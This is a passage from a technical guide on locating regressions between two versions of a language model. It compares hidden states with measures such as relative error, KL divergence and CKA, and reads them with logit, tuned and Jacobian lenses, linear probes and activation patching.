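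Feeding both versions the same text, instead of letting each generate its own, keeps their traces comparable. This is called teacher forcing. Yuan and colleagues compared two runs of one model that differed only in numerical settings. One run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. The other gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the two runs produced different words. *LLM-42* (2026) notes that one such flip can make the rest of the two outputs look dramatically different. After the flip, the hidden states belong to different tokens, so the traces disagree at every layer, including the embedding.

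This probably affected some of Chodavarapu and Xu's results. They let the cached and uncached runs generate separately and found a cosine similarity of only 0.49 between the hidden states at LLaMA 2's first layer, early in generation. That is far too low for rounding error after one layer. They also report that most pairs of runs chose different tokens at the first step, so the two runs probably had different inputs from the second step on. The average difference between the two runs' output distributions was about 11 in this experiment but only 0.11 in another on the same models. The evidence that caching changes the numbers is still sound, but the larger figures are a poor measure of rounding noise.

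Teacher forcing is also faster than generating. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) ran each prompt and its finished reply through a trusted copy of the model in one pass, which they say often processes three to five times as many tokens per second. But this doesn't test the sampler, the code that picks a token from the logits. One bug they simulated made the sampler pick at random from the top few tokens 1% of the time, regardless of their logits. This bug wouldn't change any hidden states when the text is fixed.

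If both versions of the model process only replies written by the old version, the comparison may miss the passages where the new version goes wrong. Running both on replies from each version avoids this but takes twice as much compute.

### How much to store

Consider a model with 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 coordinates, each stored in two bytes. Recording once per layer takes

$$32 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 = 262{,}144 \text{ bytes},$$

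or about 262 kB per token. A thousand prompts of 500 tokens then take about 131 GB. Recording after the attention blocks as well doubles this to 262 GB, and using four-byte values doubles it again.

Most of this data doesn't need to stay on disk. Engineers can save one reference trace, compare the new version's states with it as the model computes them, and keep only the measurements. Five four-byte measurements at each of 32 layers take 640 bytes per token, or 320 MB for the whole set. But engineers can't later decode the discarded states into tokens or apply a new measure to them. Keeping the full states for a few dozen prompts makes both possible for those prompts.

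Averaging the hidden states before comparing two runs can hide a fault. If the fault pushes half the states in one direction and the other half equally far in the opposite direction, the average doesn't change. Averaging the size of each state's difference between the runs avoids this cancellation, but it still hides which prompts and positions the fault affected.

Karvonen and colleagues compress each state with a random projection, which multiplies it by a random matrix with few rows. They use the same matrix for both versions and compare the shorter vectors. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that such projections roughly preserve distances. Projecting 4,096 coordinates to 32 would shrink the 131 GB trace to about 1 GB. After rescaling, the estimated length of a difference would typically be off by about an eighth. The projection doesn't show which coordinates changed, and it could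 average away a large error in a single coordinate.

Using these compressed states, Karvonen and colleagues could distinguish a model with 4-bit weights from the original almost perfectly with two output tokens, while a method that used only the chosen tokens needed up to 300. Detecting an 8-bit cache was harder and took as many as 16 to 20 tokens in the noisiest of their three models.

### Six measures of difference

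Let $h$ be a hidden state from the reference run, $h'$ the matching state from the new run, and $\delta = h' - h$.

**Maximum absolute difference** is the largest absolute value in $\delta$. It can reveal a fault in a single coordinate, but it can't distinguish one wrong coordinate from a thousand, and massive activations can dominate it. In BF16, a coordinate near 1,000 can only hold multiples of 4, so a harmless rounding difference there may be larger than the value of an ordinary coordinate.

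**Relative error** is $\lVert\delta\rVert / \lVert h\rVert$, the length of the difference divided by the length of the reference state. It accounts for the stream's growth with depth, but massive activations can hide errors in other coordinates. If one coordinate is 1,000 and the other 4,095 are about 1, setting those 4,095 to zero gives a relative error of only 6.4%.

**Signal-to-noise ratio** puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale:

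$$\mathrm{SNR} = 20 \log_{10} \frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\lVert\delta\rVert} \text{ decibels (dB)}$$

A relative error of 1% is an SNR of 40 dB, and 10% is 20 dB. For a single state, SNR misses the same errors as relative error does, but averages over several states can differ. Suppose two states of equal length have relative errors of 0.1% and 100%, or 60 dB and 0 dB. Their average SNR is 30 dB, which looks acceptable even though one state is badly wrong. Adding up the squared errors before taking the logarithm gives 3 dB, which makes the problem obvious. Experiments are needed to show which way of summarising SNR best tracks a compressed model's performance.

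**Cosine distance** is one minus the cosine similarity of $h$ and $h'$, and it ignores any change in length. A relative error $r$ at right angles to the state gives a cosine distance of only about $r^2/2$, so a limit of 0.001 allows an error of about 4.5%. Engineers should compute it in at least FP32, because a similarity of 0.999 rounds to 1 in BF16.

**KL divergence** compares predictions instead of vectors. Apply the final normalisation and unembedding to both states, and convert the logits into probabilities $p$ for the reference and $q$ for the new version. Then

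$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p_t \log\frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

over all tokens $t$ in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions match. Like any decoding into tokens, it can miss information that only later blocks use.

These measures can disagree. For example, suppose the reference state is (3, 4, 0), one faulty version doubles it to (6, 8, 0), and another changes it to (3, 4, 1). Suppose also that, after RMS normalisation, the first two coordinates are the logits for the only two tokens in the vocabulary.

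| Measure | (6, 8, 0) | (3, 4, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum absolute difference | 4 | 1 |
| Relative error | 100% | 20% |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0 dB | 14 dB |
| Cosine distance | 0 | 0.019 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.000005 |

The doubled state is five times worse than the second fault by relative error, but its cosine distance from the reference is zero. Either measure could be the better guide. A block that normalises its input receives the same vector from the doubled state as from the reference, so its output is unchanged. But that output is added to a stream twice as long, which halves its relative effect. The second fault barely changes the prediction at this layer, but it could cause errors in a later block that reads the third coordinate.

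**Centred kernel alignment** (CKA) compares whole sets of states. It works even when the two streams have different widths, as does KL divergence if the two models share a vocabulary. Put the states for the same $n$ tokens into the rows of two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, and subtract each column's mean. The linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

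where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A value of 1 means that the states have the same pattern of similarities to each other in both versions. Rotating or uniformly rescaling one set doesn't change the result. Neither does adding the same vector to every state, so CKA would completely miss a bug that did this.

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) found that standard CKA gives high scores even to pairs of random matrices when the data has many dimensions and few samples. For two matrices of independent random numbers with $n$ rows and $d$ columns each, the expected score is about $d/(n+d)$, which is 0.89 for 500 tokens and 4,096 coordinates. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless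 describes CKA as reliable for such data.

A debiased version of the score corrects for this. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that adding noise could raise the standard score but did not raise the debiased one. Superposition can also distort measures of alignment, and debiasing doesn't fix that. When the two model versions have the same width and matching axes, the direct measures are usually easier to interpret.

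### Baseline noise

No measure has a universal threshold. The usual approach is to record how much runs that should be equivalent differ, then flag a new version only if its difference falls outside that range.

Equivalent runs can differ even when the sampler always takes the top token. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt through Qwen3 235B produced 80 different replies. In a post that Willison (2025) quotes, the AI company Thinking Machines argued that the main cause is the changing load on the server, rather than the popular explanation that processors finish their parallel work in an unpredictable order. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size depends on how many other people are using it.

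*Detent* (2026) describes how batch size affects the numbers. The software chooses its GPU routines, called kernels, and their settings based on batch size, and those choices determine how the kernels group the numbers they add. Karvonen and colleagues note that in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLP blocks, other requests in the batch can even affect which blocks a token uses.

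A kernel is batch-invariant if its output for a given item is the same, bit for bit, whatever else is in the batch. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) states the condition formally. If an item appears at position $i$ of batch $B$ and position $j$ of batch $B'$, the kernel $K$ must satisfy

$$K(B)_i = K(B')_j$$

for every pair of batches that contain it. DeepSeek's bit-for-bit identical routines meet this condition, and *DeepSeek-V4* reports minimal overhead and describes them as helpful for debugging. They don't remove every source of variation. According to *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025), splitting each layer across a different number of GPUs can still change the result.

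Running the same prompts in the same batches on one machine, with deterministic kernels, can reduce the baseline difference to exactly zero. A zero baseline is the right standard if the new code is supposed to produce bit-identical results. It is too strict for most code changes, because a harmless change in the order of addition would be flagged at every layer. The baseline runs should therefore vary whatever the code change is allowed to vary.

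Yuan and colleagues' experiment could serve as a template. They ran four models in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. In BF16, one reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition maths problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the configurations, compared with zero in FP32. A benchmark score can therefore fall noticeably without a regression.

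Deciding which runs count as equivalent takes judgement. Karvonen and colleagues pooled runs from different GPUs and inference programs to set their thresholds. For one model, a program they had expected to be equivalent produced tokens that differed from the reference about as much as those produced with the cache compressed to 8 bits. They left that program out of the main baseline because including it would have made a real change of that size look normal. *TTrace* instead estimates the expected rounding error by slightly perturbing the inputs.

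Each layer needs its own threshold. Zhu and colleagues found that the mean squared error of BF16 runs, measured against an FP32 reference, grew exponentially with depth, and that some layers contributed much more than others. Part of this growth may occur because the stream itself grows and mean squared error is an absolute measure. They also divided the error after each attention block into new rounding error, error inherited from lower layers, and error from earlier tokens that arrives through the cache.

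The noise also has a long tail. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, changed the input embeddings of two models in extremely small steps. Most steps had no effect on the final hidden state, but a few made it jump. A threshold set at the mean plus three standard deviations is suited to a bell-shaped spread and could be badly wrong here. It is safer to set the threshold at a high percentile of the differences measured in clean comparisons.

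### Correcting for many comparisons

Suppose an engineer tests 80 layers with 5 measures and sets each threshold so that a clean run exceeds it 1% of the time. That makes 400 tests, so a clean run will set off an average of

$$400 \times 0.01 = 4$$

false alarms. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be

$$1 - 0.99^{400} \approx 98\%.$$

Measurements at different layers aren't independent. Each layer receives the sum from the layer below, so a chance deviation in an early layer can appear in dozens of later ones. Some measures are also redundant. For a single state, relative error and signal-to-noise ratio contain the same information, so they always flag a deviation together.

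Correlation between the tests doesn't change the average of four false alarms per clean run, but it makes them cluster. In the extreme case where all 400 tests always agree, 99% of clean runs have no false alarms and 1% have 400. Real tests fall somewhere between independence and full agreement, so many clean runs may have no false alarms while a few have them across a whole block of layers. Thirty alarms in neighbouring layers are therefore weaker evidence of a regression than thirty independent alarms would be.

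The simplest fix is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed false-alarm rate by the number of tests. It works no matter how the tests are correlated, but here it limits the false-alarm rate for each test to 0.0025%, or 1 in 40,000. A few dozen clean runs are too few to estimate such a rare event directly.

A better method treats the whole comparison as one test. Engineers divide every measurement in a comparison by its typical clean value at that layer and keep only the largest ratio. After doing this for 99 clean comparisons, they raise an alarm only if the new version's largest ratio exceeds all 99. If the new version is clean and the comparisons are interchangeable, this happens 1% of the time, and that rate already accounts for correlations between layers. Pairs that share runs give less information than the same number of independent pairs. For example, twelve configurations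 make 66 pairs, but each configuration appears in 11 of them. Engineers should also check that the stricter threshold still catches a fault they have introduced on purpose (a positive control).

Chodavarapu and Xu used a more lenient correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It limits the expected share of alarms that are false, so it suits mapping many affected layers. It is less suited to finding where a fault began, because a single false alarm in an early layer would send the engineer to the wrong place. In their study, 89 of the 90 layers tested across three models differed significantly between cached and uncached runs. With enough data, even a tiny difference will be statistically significant, so the size of the difference still matters.

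## Reading what an intermediate state contains

A measure such as relative error shows how far apart two hidden states are, but not what one contains and the other lacks. A lens helps by turning a hidden state into a score for each token in the vocabulary. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict one property from the state, such as which country a question is about.

### The logit lens

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. It applies the model's own final steps to an intermediate state. For the state $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$, with $W_U$ for the unembedding,

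$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

where norm is the final normalisation and softmax converts logits into probabilities. An engineer then lists the tokens with the highest scores. The result is the prediction the model would make if every later block wrote nothing. The method needs no training data.

The logit lens works poorly in early layers. Belrose and colleagues show a prompt on which it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo 2.7B, which has 32 layers. It also failed to produce plausible predictions for BLOOM, another open model. They say one reason is that a model may represent the same feature differently at different depths, while the lens decodes every layer as if it were the last. Nonsense tokens at an early layer therefore suggest a fault only if the old version gave sensible ones there.

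The lens also misses anything the unembedding doesn't read, such as the error in the third number of the toy model from the first section.

If an update such as compression has changed the unembedding matrix, identical hidden states from the old and new versions will give different readings. Decoding both versions' states with the old normalisation and unembedding solves this, since any remaining difference must then come from the states.

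### The tuned lens

The tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

To find the matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$, engineers freeze the model, run it on ordinary text, and adjust both until the lens's prediction is as close as possible to the model's final prediction. The text needs no labels because the model's own output is the target. Belrose and colleagues found that the tuned lens predicted the next token substantially better than the logit lens. They also found that the features that most influenced the tuned lens's output influenced the model's output too.

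But a lens trained to match the final answer may show that answer too early. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5, using questions that require an unspoken intermediate step (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026). For one question, the intermediate step was "Mars" and the answer was "red". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the model onward. "Mars" appeared lower in the ranking, and only at some layers. An engineer using this lens to find where a new version lost "Mars" could easily miss the layer where it happened.

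Gurnee and colleagues found that $A_\ell$ barely changed the state in the first third of the model. Nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens there came from $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input. Good average predictions at those depths are therefore weak evidence of what a particular state contains.

Another risk of training a separate tuned lens for each version is that the new lens can learn to correct for damage that the model's later blocks can't. The two readings would then match even though the new version is broken. Applying the old version's lens to both versions avoids this if they still share axes, as LLaMA and Vicuna largely did.

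### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues calculate the correction from the model's internal cause and effect instead of training it to match the output. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each number in one vector changes when each number in another changes slightly. Their Jacobian lens uses

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{JLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

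The average runs over prompts, token positions $t$, and every position $t'$ from $t$ onward. The lens therefore shows tokens that the state tends to make the model produce immediately or later in the text.

The calculation needs unlabelled text and access to the model's gradients. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, although ten were enough to beat the other two lenses on their tests. Once a layer's matrix has been calculated, decoding a state takes one more matrix multiplication than it does with the logit lens.

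*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to measure a model's uncertainty, writes all three lenses as $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(\rho h_\ell))$. The lenses differ only in the map $\rho$, which leaves the state unchanged in the logit lens, applies the learned correction in the tuned lens, and multiplies by $J_\ell$ in the Jacobian lens. The survey also describes the R-lens, another design from 2026, which uses a more faithful map at early layers.

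The Jacobian lens can show the order of the steps in a calculation. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered 49. In the lens readings, 21 reached the top rank roughly 70% of the way through the model, 42 about 8% further up, and 49 only in the final layers. If a new version got this calculation wrong and its readings contained 21 but never 42, the multiplication would be the first step to investigate.

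Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps. The Jacobian lens recovered those steps best on all six, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. The tuned lens came last. These results favour the Jacobian lens for finding intermediate steps, but Gurnee and colleagues developed that lens, chose the prompts and ran the comparison. They also found it the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token. They describe the logit lens as very useful in practice.

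The Jacobian lens also has limits. It can identify only concepts that are single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them. In about the first third of the model the readings are mostly noise, and even at later layers Gurnee and colleagues sometimes couldn't interpret them. They estimated that combinations of up to 25 of the lens's token directions explain at most 10% of the variance in the hidden states. Two versions of a model could therefore differ a great deal in the part of the hidden states that the lens doesn't describe well.

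Some newer methods describe a hidden state in sentences, for example by inserting it into a prompt and asking the model to explain it, or by training another model to answer questions about it. Gurnee and colleagues note that these methods can express relations between concepts but require much more computation and may invent content. In a comparison of two model versions, an invented detail could look like a regression.

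### Linear probes

Lenses are limited to properties that correspond to tokens, while a probe can test for anything that someone can label. Alain and Bengio proposed linear probes in 2016. For a yes-or-no property, the probe computes

$$p(\text{yes} \mid h_\ell) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h_\ell + b)}}$$

where the vector $w$ and the number $b$ are learned. With more than two possible answers, each has its own $w$ and $b$, and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

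To build a probe, engineers collect inputs with known labels and record the hidden state at the same layer and token position for each. They fit $w$ and $b$ on part of the data, usually with a penalty on large weights, and measure accuracy on the rest. They repeat this at every layer. Rescaling each coordinate to a similar range before fitting stops massive activations from dominating the fit.

A probe's accuracy is evidence that the states contain the property only if it is measured on new examples. In $d$ dimensions, a linear classifier can perfectly fit any yes-or-no labelling of up to $d + 1$ points, unless the points line up in a special way. With 4,096 coordinates and 4,000 training examples, a linear probe could therefore score 100% on the training examples even if the labels were random.

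### Probe accuracy at each layer

Plotting accuracy on new examples against depth shows where the information becomes available and where it disappears. Two versions of a model may give the same wrong answer but have very different curves.

In this invented example, a model with 32 layers answers questions such as "What currency do people use in the country where this landmark stands?" The landmarks are in ten countries, none of which uses the euro. The developers make two new versions, one by compressing the weights and the other by fine-tuning. Both new versions answer "euro" to 500 test questions that the old version answers correctly. A check that compares only the output text would find no difference between the two failures.

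For each version and layer, an engineer trains a fresh probe to identify the country from the hidden state at the last token of the question. None of the landmarks in the test questions appear in the training questions. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| After layer | Old version | Compressed version | Fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11% | 10% | 11% |
| 8 | 24% | 13% | 25% |
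| 12 | 71% | 16% | 70% |
| 16 | 93% | 19% | 92% |
| 20 | 94% | 18% | 93% |
| 24 | 90% | 17% | 31% |
| 28 | 82% | 15% | 18% |
| 32 | 74% | 14% | 15% |

In the compressed version, the country never becomes readable at this position, so the search should start between layers 4 and 12, where the old version's accuracy climbs. In the fine-tuned version, the country is as readable as in the old one up to layer 20, but is no longer readable by layer 24. The early layers seem to work, so the engineer should look for a block between layers 20 and 24 that erases or overwrites the information.

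A third version might match the old version's curve at every layer and still answer "euro". The country would then be present, but the model would be failing to use it or to retrieve the right currency. A second set of probes, trained to identify the currency, could show whether the right answer ever formed.

The old version's curve falls from 94% to 74% accuracy in the last 12 layers, perhaps because the model no longer uses the country once it has computed the currency. An engineer who looked at the other curves without this one might mistake a normal decline for damage.

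Even a large drop doesn't prove that the information is gone. It may still be in the states at the landmark's own tokens, where later attention heads can read it, so those positions need probes too. It could also be in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Training new probes for each version at least rules out a simple change of direction, which can make an old probe fail after an update even though the information remains.

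### Controls for probes

A probe's accuracy on random labels measures how much it can memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a control that gives each distinct word a random label, kept the same in the training and test data. Because the labels are arbitrary, a probe can predict them only by learning which word goes with which label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. A probe that scores 92% on the real labels and 88% on the random ones has a selectivity of only 4 points, so its high accuracy is weak evidence that the model represents the real labels.

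A second control is to test the probe on different kinds of prompts than it was trained on. If every training question about Norway begins "In which Nordic country" and every question about Japan begins "In which Asian country", the probe may learn to recognise the wording. Splitting the questions at random would hide this problem because the same wording would appear in both the training and test sets. A better split keeps the test questions' templates and landmarks out of the training set entirely.

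The probe should also outperform a classifier that sees only the text. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) give a clear example of why this matters. They gave two open models the names and descriptions of cybersecurity techniques and weaknesses and asked for the official identifiers. They then trained probes to detect when a model had given an identifier that wasn't in the catalogue.

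The probes were evaluated by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen error higher than a randomly chosen correct answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The probe for Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.944, but a classifier that saw only the identifiers scored 0.983. The same identifiers could appear in both the training and test data, so this classifier may simply have learned which ones were fake.

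Engineers comparing two versions should run all these controls on both. They should also refit the probes on several samples of the training data, because the difference between the two curves could come from chance in the fitting.

### Present information and used information

Passing these controls shows that information is present, but the model may not be using it. Activation patching tests for use by changing the information and checking whether the output changes.

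Gurnee and colleagues ran a test of this kind on eight short passages whose language was obvious but never named. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 four tasks for each passage:

- name the language
- answer a question that depended on the language, such as naming a famous author who wrote in it
- continue the passage
- say whether the passage switched languages partway through

The language's name appeared in the Jacobian lens about equally often in all four tasks. The researchers then swapped the state's components along the directions for the true language and another language, such as Spanish and French. This changed the answers to the first two tasks on essentially every trial, for example from "García Márquez" to "Victor Hugo" for a Spanish passage. The swap had little effect on the other two tasks, and the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The same difference in lens readings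 between two versions of a model could therefore be serious for one task and harmless for another.

Models can also use information that a lens doesn't show, so a token's absence from a lens reading is weak evidence that the model lacks the information. In another experiment, the model continued fixed-width text and broke the lines at about the right place, but almost no numbers appeared in the lens. The numbers did appear when the researchers asked the model how many characters a line contained.

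Probes can be misleading about which part of a state matters, because a probe could get most of its signal from a part that has little effect on the answer. For 90 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, Gurnee and colleagues built a probe direction by averaging the states that implied one concept and subtracting the average for all the concepts. They split this direction into a combination of 25 Jacobian lens directions, which contained only about 10–15% of the probe's variance, and a remainder. Swapping the lens part for the matching part of another concept's direction changed the answer as expected on 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so on only 28%, and this fell to 6% when they stopped the change from spreading into the lens directions.

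### How much hidden states add to the outputs

Reading hidden states takes extra work, so it matters whether doing so helps detect errors that the outputs don't already reveal. Li and colleagues measured this on the task of recalling identifiers and on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, where an error meant choosing the wrong option. They tested Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with about 8,700 responses per model for the recall task and 1,750 for the multiple-choice questions.

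Their baseline combined five kinds of information: the answer itself, its text, surface features such as its length, the prompt, and signals from generation such as token probabilities and agreement between repeated samples. The researchers trained one classifier on each kind and another to combine the five scores. They then added a sixth score from a probe on the hidden states at 70% of the model's depth, keeping the other five scores and the test data the same. The increase in AUROC measures how much the hidden states add to the baseline.

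| Model and task | Outputs and prompt | Hidden states alone | Everything | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, identifiers | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Llama, identifiers | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

All four gains were statistically significant, but they were much larger for multiple choice, even though the hidden states were better at detecting errors in the identifiers. Li and colleagues explain that the baseline for identifiers was already close to 1, so the hidden states could add very little. The gains are more alike as a share of the distance between the baseline and 1, at 14% for both models on identifiers, and 16% for Qwen and 24% for Llama on multiple choice.

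Llama's larger share seems to come partly from a weaker baseline. Llama's responses usually included a reason for the choice, but the main baseline included only the text of the chosen option. Adding the full response to the baseline reduced the gain from 0.0596 to 0.0387, or 17% of the remaining distance. A baseline that omits useful information can make hidden states look more valuable than they are.

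The choice of probe also matters. On the Qwen identifier task, one alternative probe produced a change of −0.0013, not significantly different from zero. Another raised the AUROC of the hidden states alone from 0.944 to 0.978, but increased the gain only from 0.0016 to 0.0043, because much of what it detected was already available from the outputs.

Liang and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern between tasks. Across three models, adding hidden states to features of the token probabilities changed AUROC by between −0.003 and 0.004 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On two sets of open-ended questions, the gains ranged from 0.004 to 0.036. The MMLU baselines were only about 0.77 to 0.80, which left room for larger gains. The studies used different questions and output features, and it isn't clear which difference matters most. On the open-ended questions, hidden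 states helped most with confident errors, which are hard to spot from token probabilities.

In both studies, the task was to predict whether a single model's answer was wrong. A regression test can also compare each answer with the old version's answer, a strong output signal that neither study included. Hidden states may therefore add even less to regression detection than they did in these studies. Neither study tested whether hidden states help locate the cause of a regression.

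### Lens readings and harmful changes

If lens readings could locate the cause of a regression, the changes that alter the readings most should tend to do the most harm. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó tested this in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026), using two small hybrid models, which combine attention with methods of moving information between tokens that need less computation. They disabled one component at a time and measured the average fall in accuracy on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. They also calculated the KL divergence between the logit-lens predictions with and without the component on 512 tokens of Wikipedia text.

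The divergence was almost useless for finding the harmful changes. Its correlation with the loss of accuracy was −0.070 in Qwen3.5 0.8B and −0.005 in Falcon-H1 0.5B, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship and 0 none.

The lens can draw attention to the wrong part of a model, as it did with Falcon. Each of Falcon's 36 blocks has an attention path and a state-space path, which carries a compact summary of the text forward from token to token. The largest divergences the researchers report came from the state-space paths in two late layers. But disabling all the state-space paths in the last third of the model reduced MMLU accuracy only from 56.8% to 53.8%, while disabling those in the first third reduced it to 25.5%, about the level of guessing.

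One possible explanation is that a late block can change the scores of many tokens without changing which answer scores highest, while disabling an early block disrupts many later ones, as in the layer-skipping experiment on Llama. The difference in test data may also have contributed, because the researchers measured the divergence on Wikipedia text and the harm on exam questions.

Borobia and colleagues did better with a simpler measure. For each layer of the intact model, they divided the length of the change the layer made to the stream by the length of the stream it received. This ratio had a correlation of 0.547 with the loss of accuracy in Qwen and 0.265 in Falcon, so it accounted for about 30% of the variation in harm in Qwen and 7% in Falcon. The ratio could help engineers decide which layers to examine first, but the correlation is far too weak to identify a faulty one. Both models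 have fewer than a billion parameters, and disabling a whole component is a cruder change than most regressions, so the correlations could differ for larger models or subtler faults.

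## Swapping states between two versions to find the cause

After compression or further training, the two versions' hidden states usually differ from layer 1 onward, whatever went wrong. Suppose fine-tuning slightly changes how layer 2 represents capital letters, makes layer 15 write a long vector that no later block uses, and weakens a head in layer 22 that copies a country's name to the last token. The first difference is in layer 2 and the largest is in layer 15, but the head in layer 22 causes the wrong answers. Activation patching can find that head because it measures how each difference affects the output.

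### Patching the old version's states into the new one

In its usual form, activation patching uses one model and two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of saving states from a run on "The Louvre is in", inserting them into a run on "The Colosseum is in", and watching the logits for "Paris" and "Rome". Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, extended the method to two models. To study a regression, engineers keep the prompt fixed and change only the model version:

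1. Find an input that the old version gets right and the new version gets wrong. Note the right token and the wrong token that replaced it.
2. Run the old version and save its hidden states.
3. Run the new version on the same tokens, but overwrite its hidden state after one layer and at one position with the old version's. Let the new version's remaining layers run as usual.
4. Record the logits of the two tokens.
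5. Repeat for the other layers and positions.

The KV cache should be off, so that later layers compute their keys and values from the patched state. A full sweep of a 32-layer model on a 500-token prompt takes 16,000 runs. Patching groups of positions together, such as all the tokens of a name, can reduce this to about a hundred.

### The recovered fraction

Let $D$ be the logit of the right token minus the logit of the wrong one. The recovered fraction is the share of the lost logit difference that the patch brings back:

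$$R = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{new}}}{D_{\text{old}} - D_{\text{new}}}$$

Take a question about a Norwegian landmark, to which the old version answers "krone" and the new one "euro".

| Run | Logit for "krone" | Logit for "euro" | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 9.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| New version | 6.5 | 7.5 | −1.0 |
| New version, patched | 8.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |

The recovered fraction is $(2 - (-1)) / (3 - (-1)) = 3/4$, or 75%.

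*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) uses a similar formula and notes that scores can fall below 0 or above 1. A score above 1 means that the patched run favours the right token more strongly than the old version did, and a negative score means that it favours the token less strongly than the new version did. The score is also unstable when the two versions barely differ. If $D$ is 0.1 in the old version and −0.1 in the new one, a shift of 0.4 gives a score of 2. Summing the numerators and denominators separately over many prompts before dividing keeps such cases from dominating the average.

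For a regression that affects whole replies, the log-probabilities of a good and a bad reply can replace the two logits. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) uses this measure to compare base models with versions trained on human preferences, swapping one layer's states at a time.

### Reading a layer-by-position table

The previous section's invented example included a fine-tuned model that lost track of the country between layers 20 and 24. Patching the old version's states into it might give these recovered fractions:

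| Patched after layer | Landmark tokens | Other earlier tokens | Last token | All tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 12 | 3% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 20 | 1% | 1% | 5% | 6% |
| 24 | 0% | 0% | 88% | 90% |
| 28 | 0% | 0% | 96% | 97% |
| 32 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

After layer 20, even replacing the states at every position recovers only 6%, because the new version's remaining layers damage the good states. Replacing them after layer 24, once that damage has occurred, recovers 90%. Most of the harm therefore happens in layers 21 to 24. The landmark column stays near zero at every layer, so changes in the states at those tokens explain little of the failure.

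The 100% in the bottom row doesn't help locate the fault, because it would appear whichever layer the fault was in. Replacing the states at every position discards everything the new version computed up to that layer, which amounts to joining the old version's lower layers to the new version's upper ones (called model stitching). After the last layer, only the new version's final normalisation and unembedding remain, so recovery is complete if those are unchanged. The useful information is the depth at which recovery rises rather than where it is highest. If the fault had been in layer 3, the last column would have been close to 100% from layer 4 onward.

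### Patching in the other direction

Inserting the new version's states into the old one tests whether they break an answer the old version got right. The fraction of the drop in $D$ that the patch reproduces is $(D_{\text{old}} - D_{\text{patched}}) / (D_{\text{old}} - D_{\text{new}})$. In the Norwegian example, if patching all tokens after layer 20 leaves $D$ at 2.8, the fraction is 5%. If patching after layer 24 lowers $D$ to −0.8, it is 95%. The old version's upper layers evidently still produce the right answer from the new version's states after layer 20, but not from its states after layer 24, so patching in either direction points to the same four layers.

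Restoration shows that the old state is sufficient to bring the right answer back when the rest of the run comes from the new version. Breakage shows that the old state is necessary to keep the right answer when the rest comes from the old version. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that one doesn't imply the other. Suppose an update has damaged two heads, A and B:

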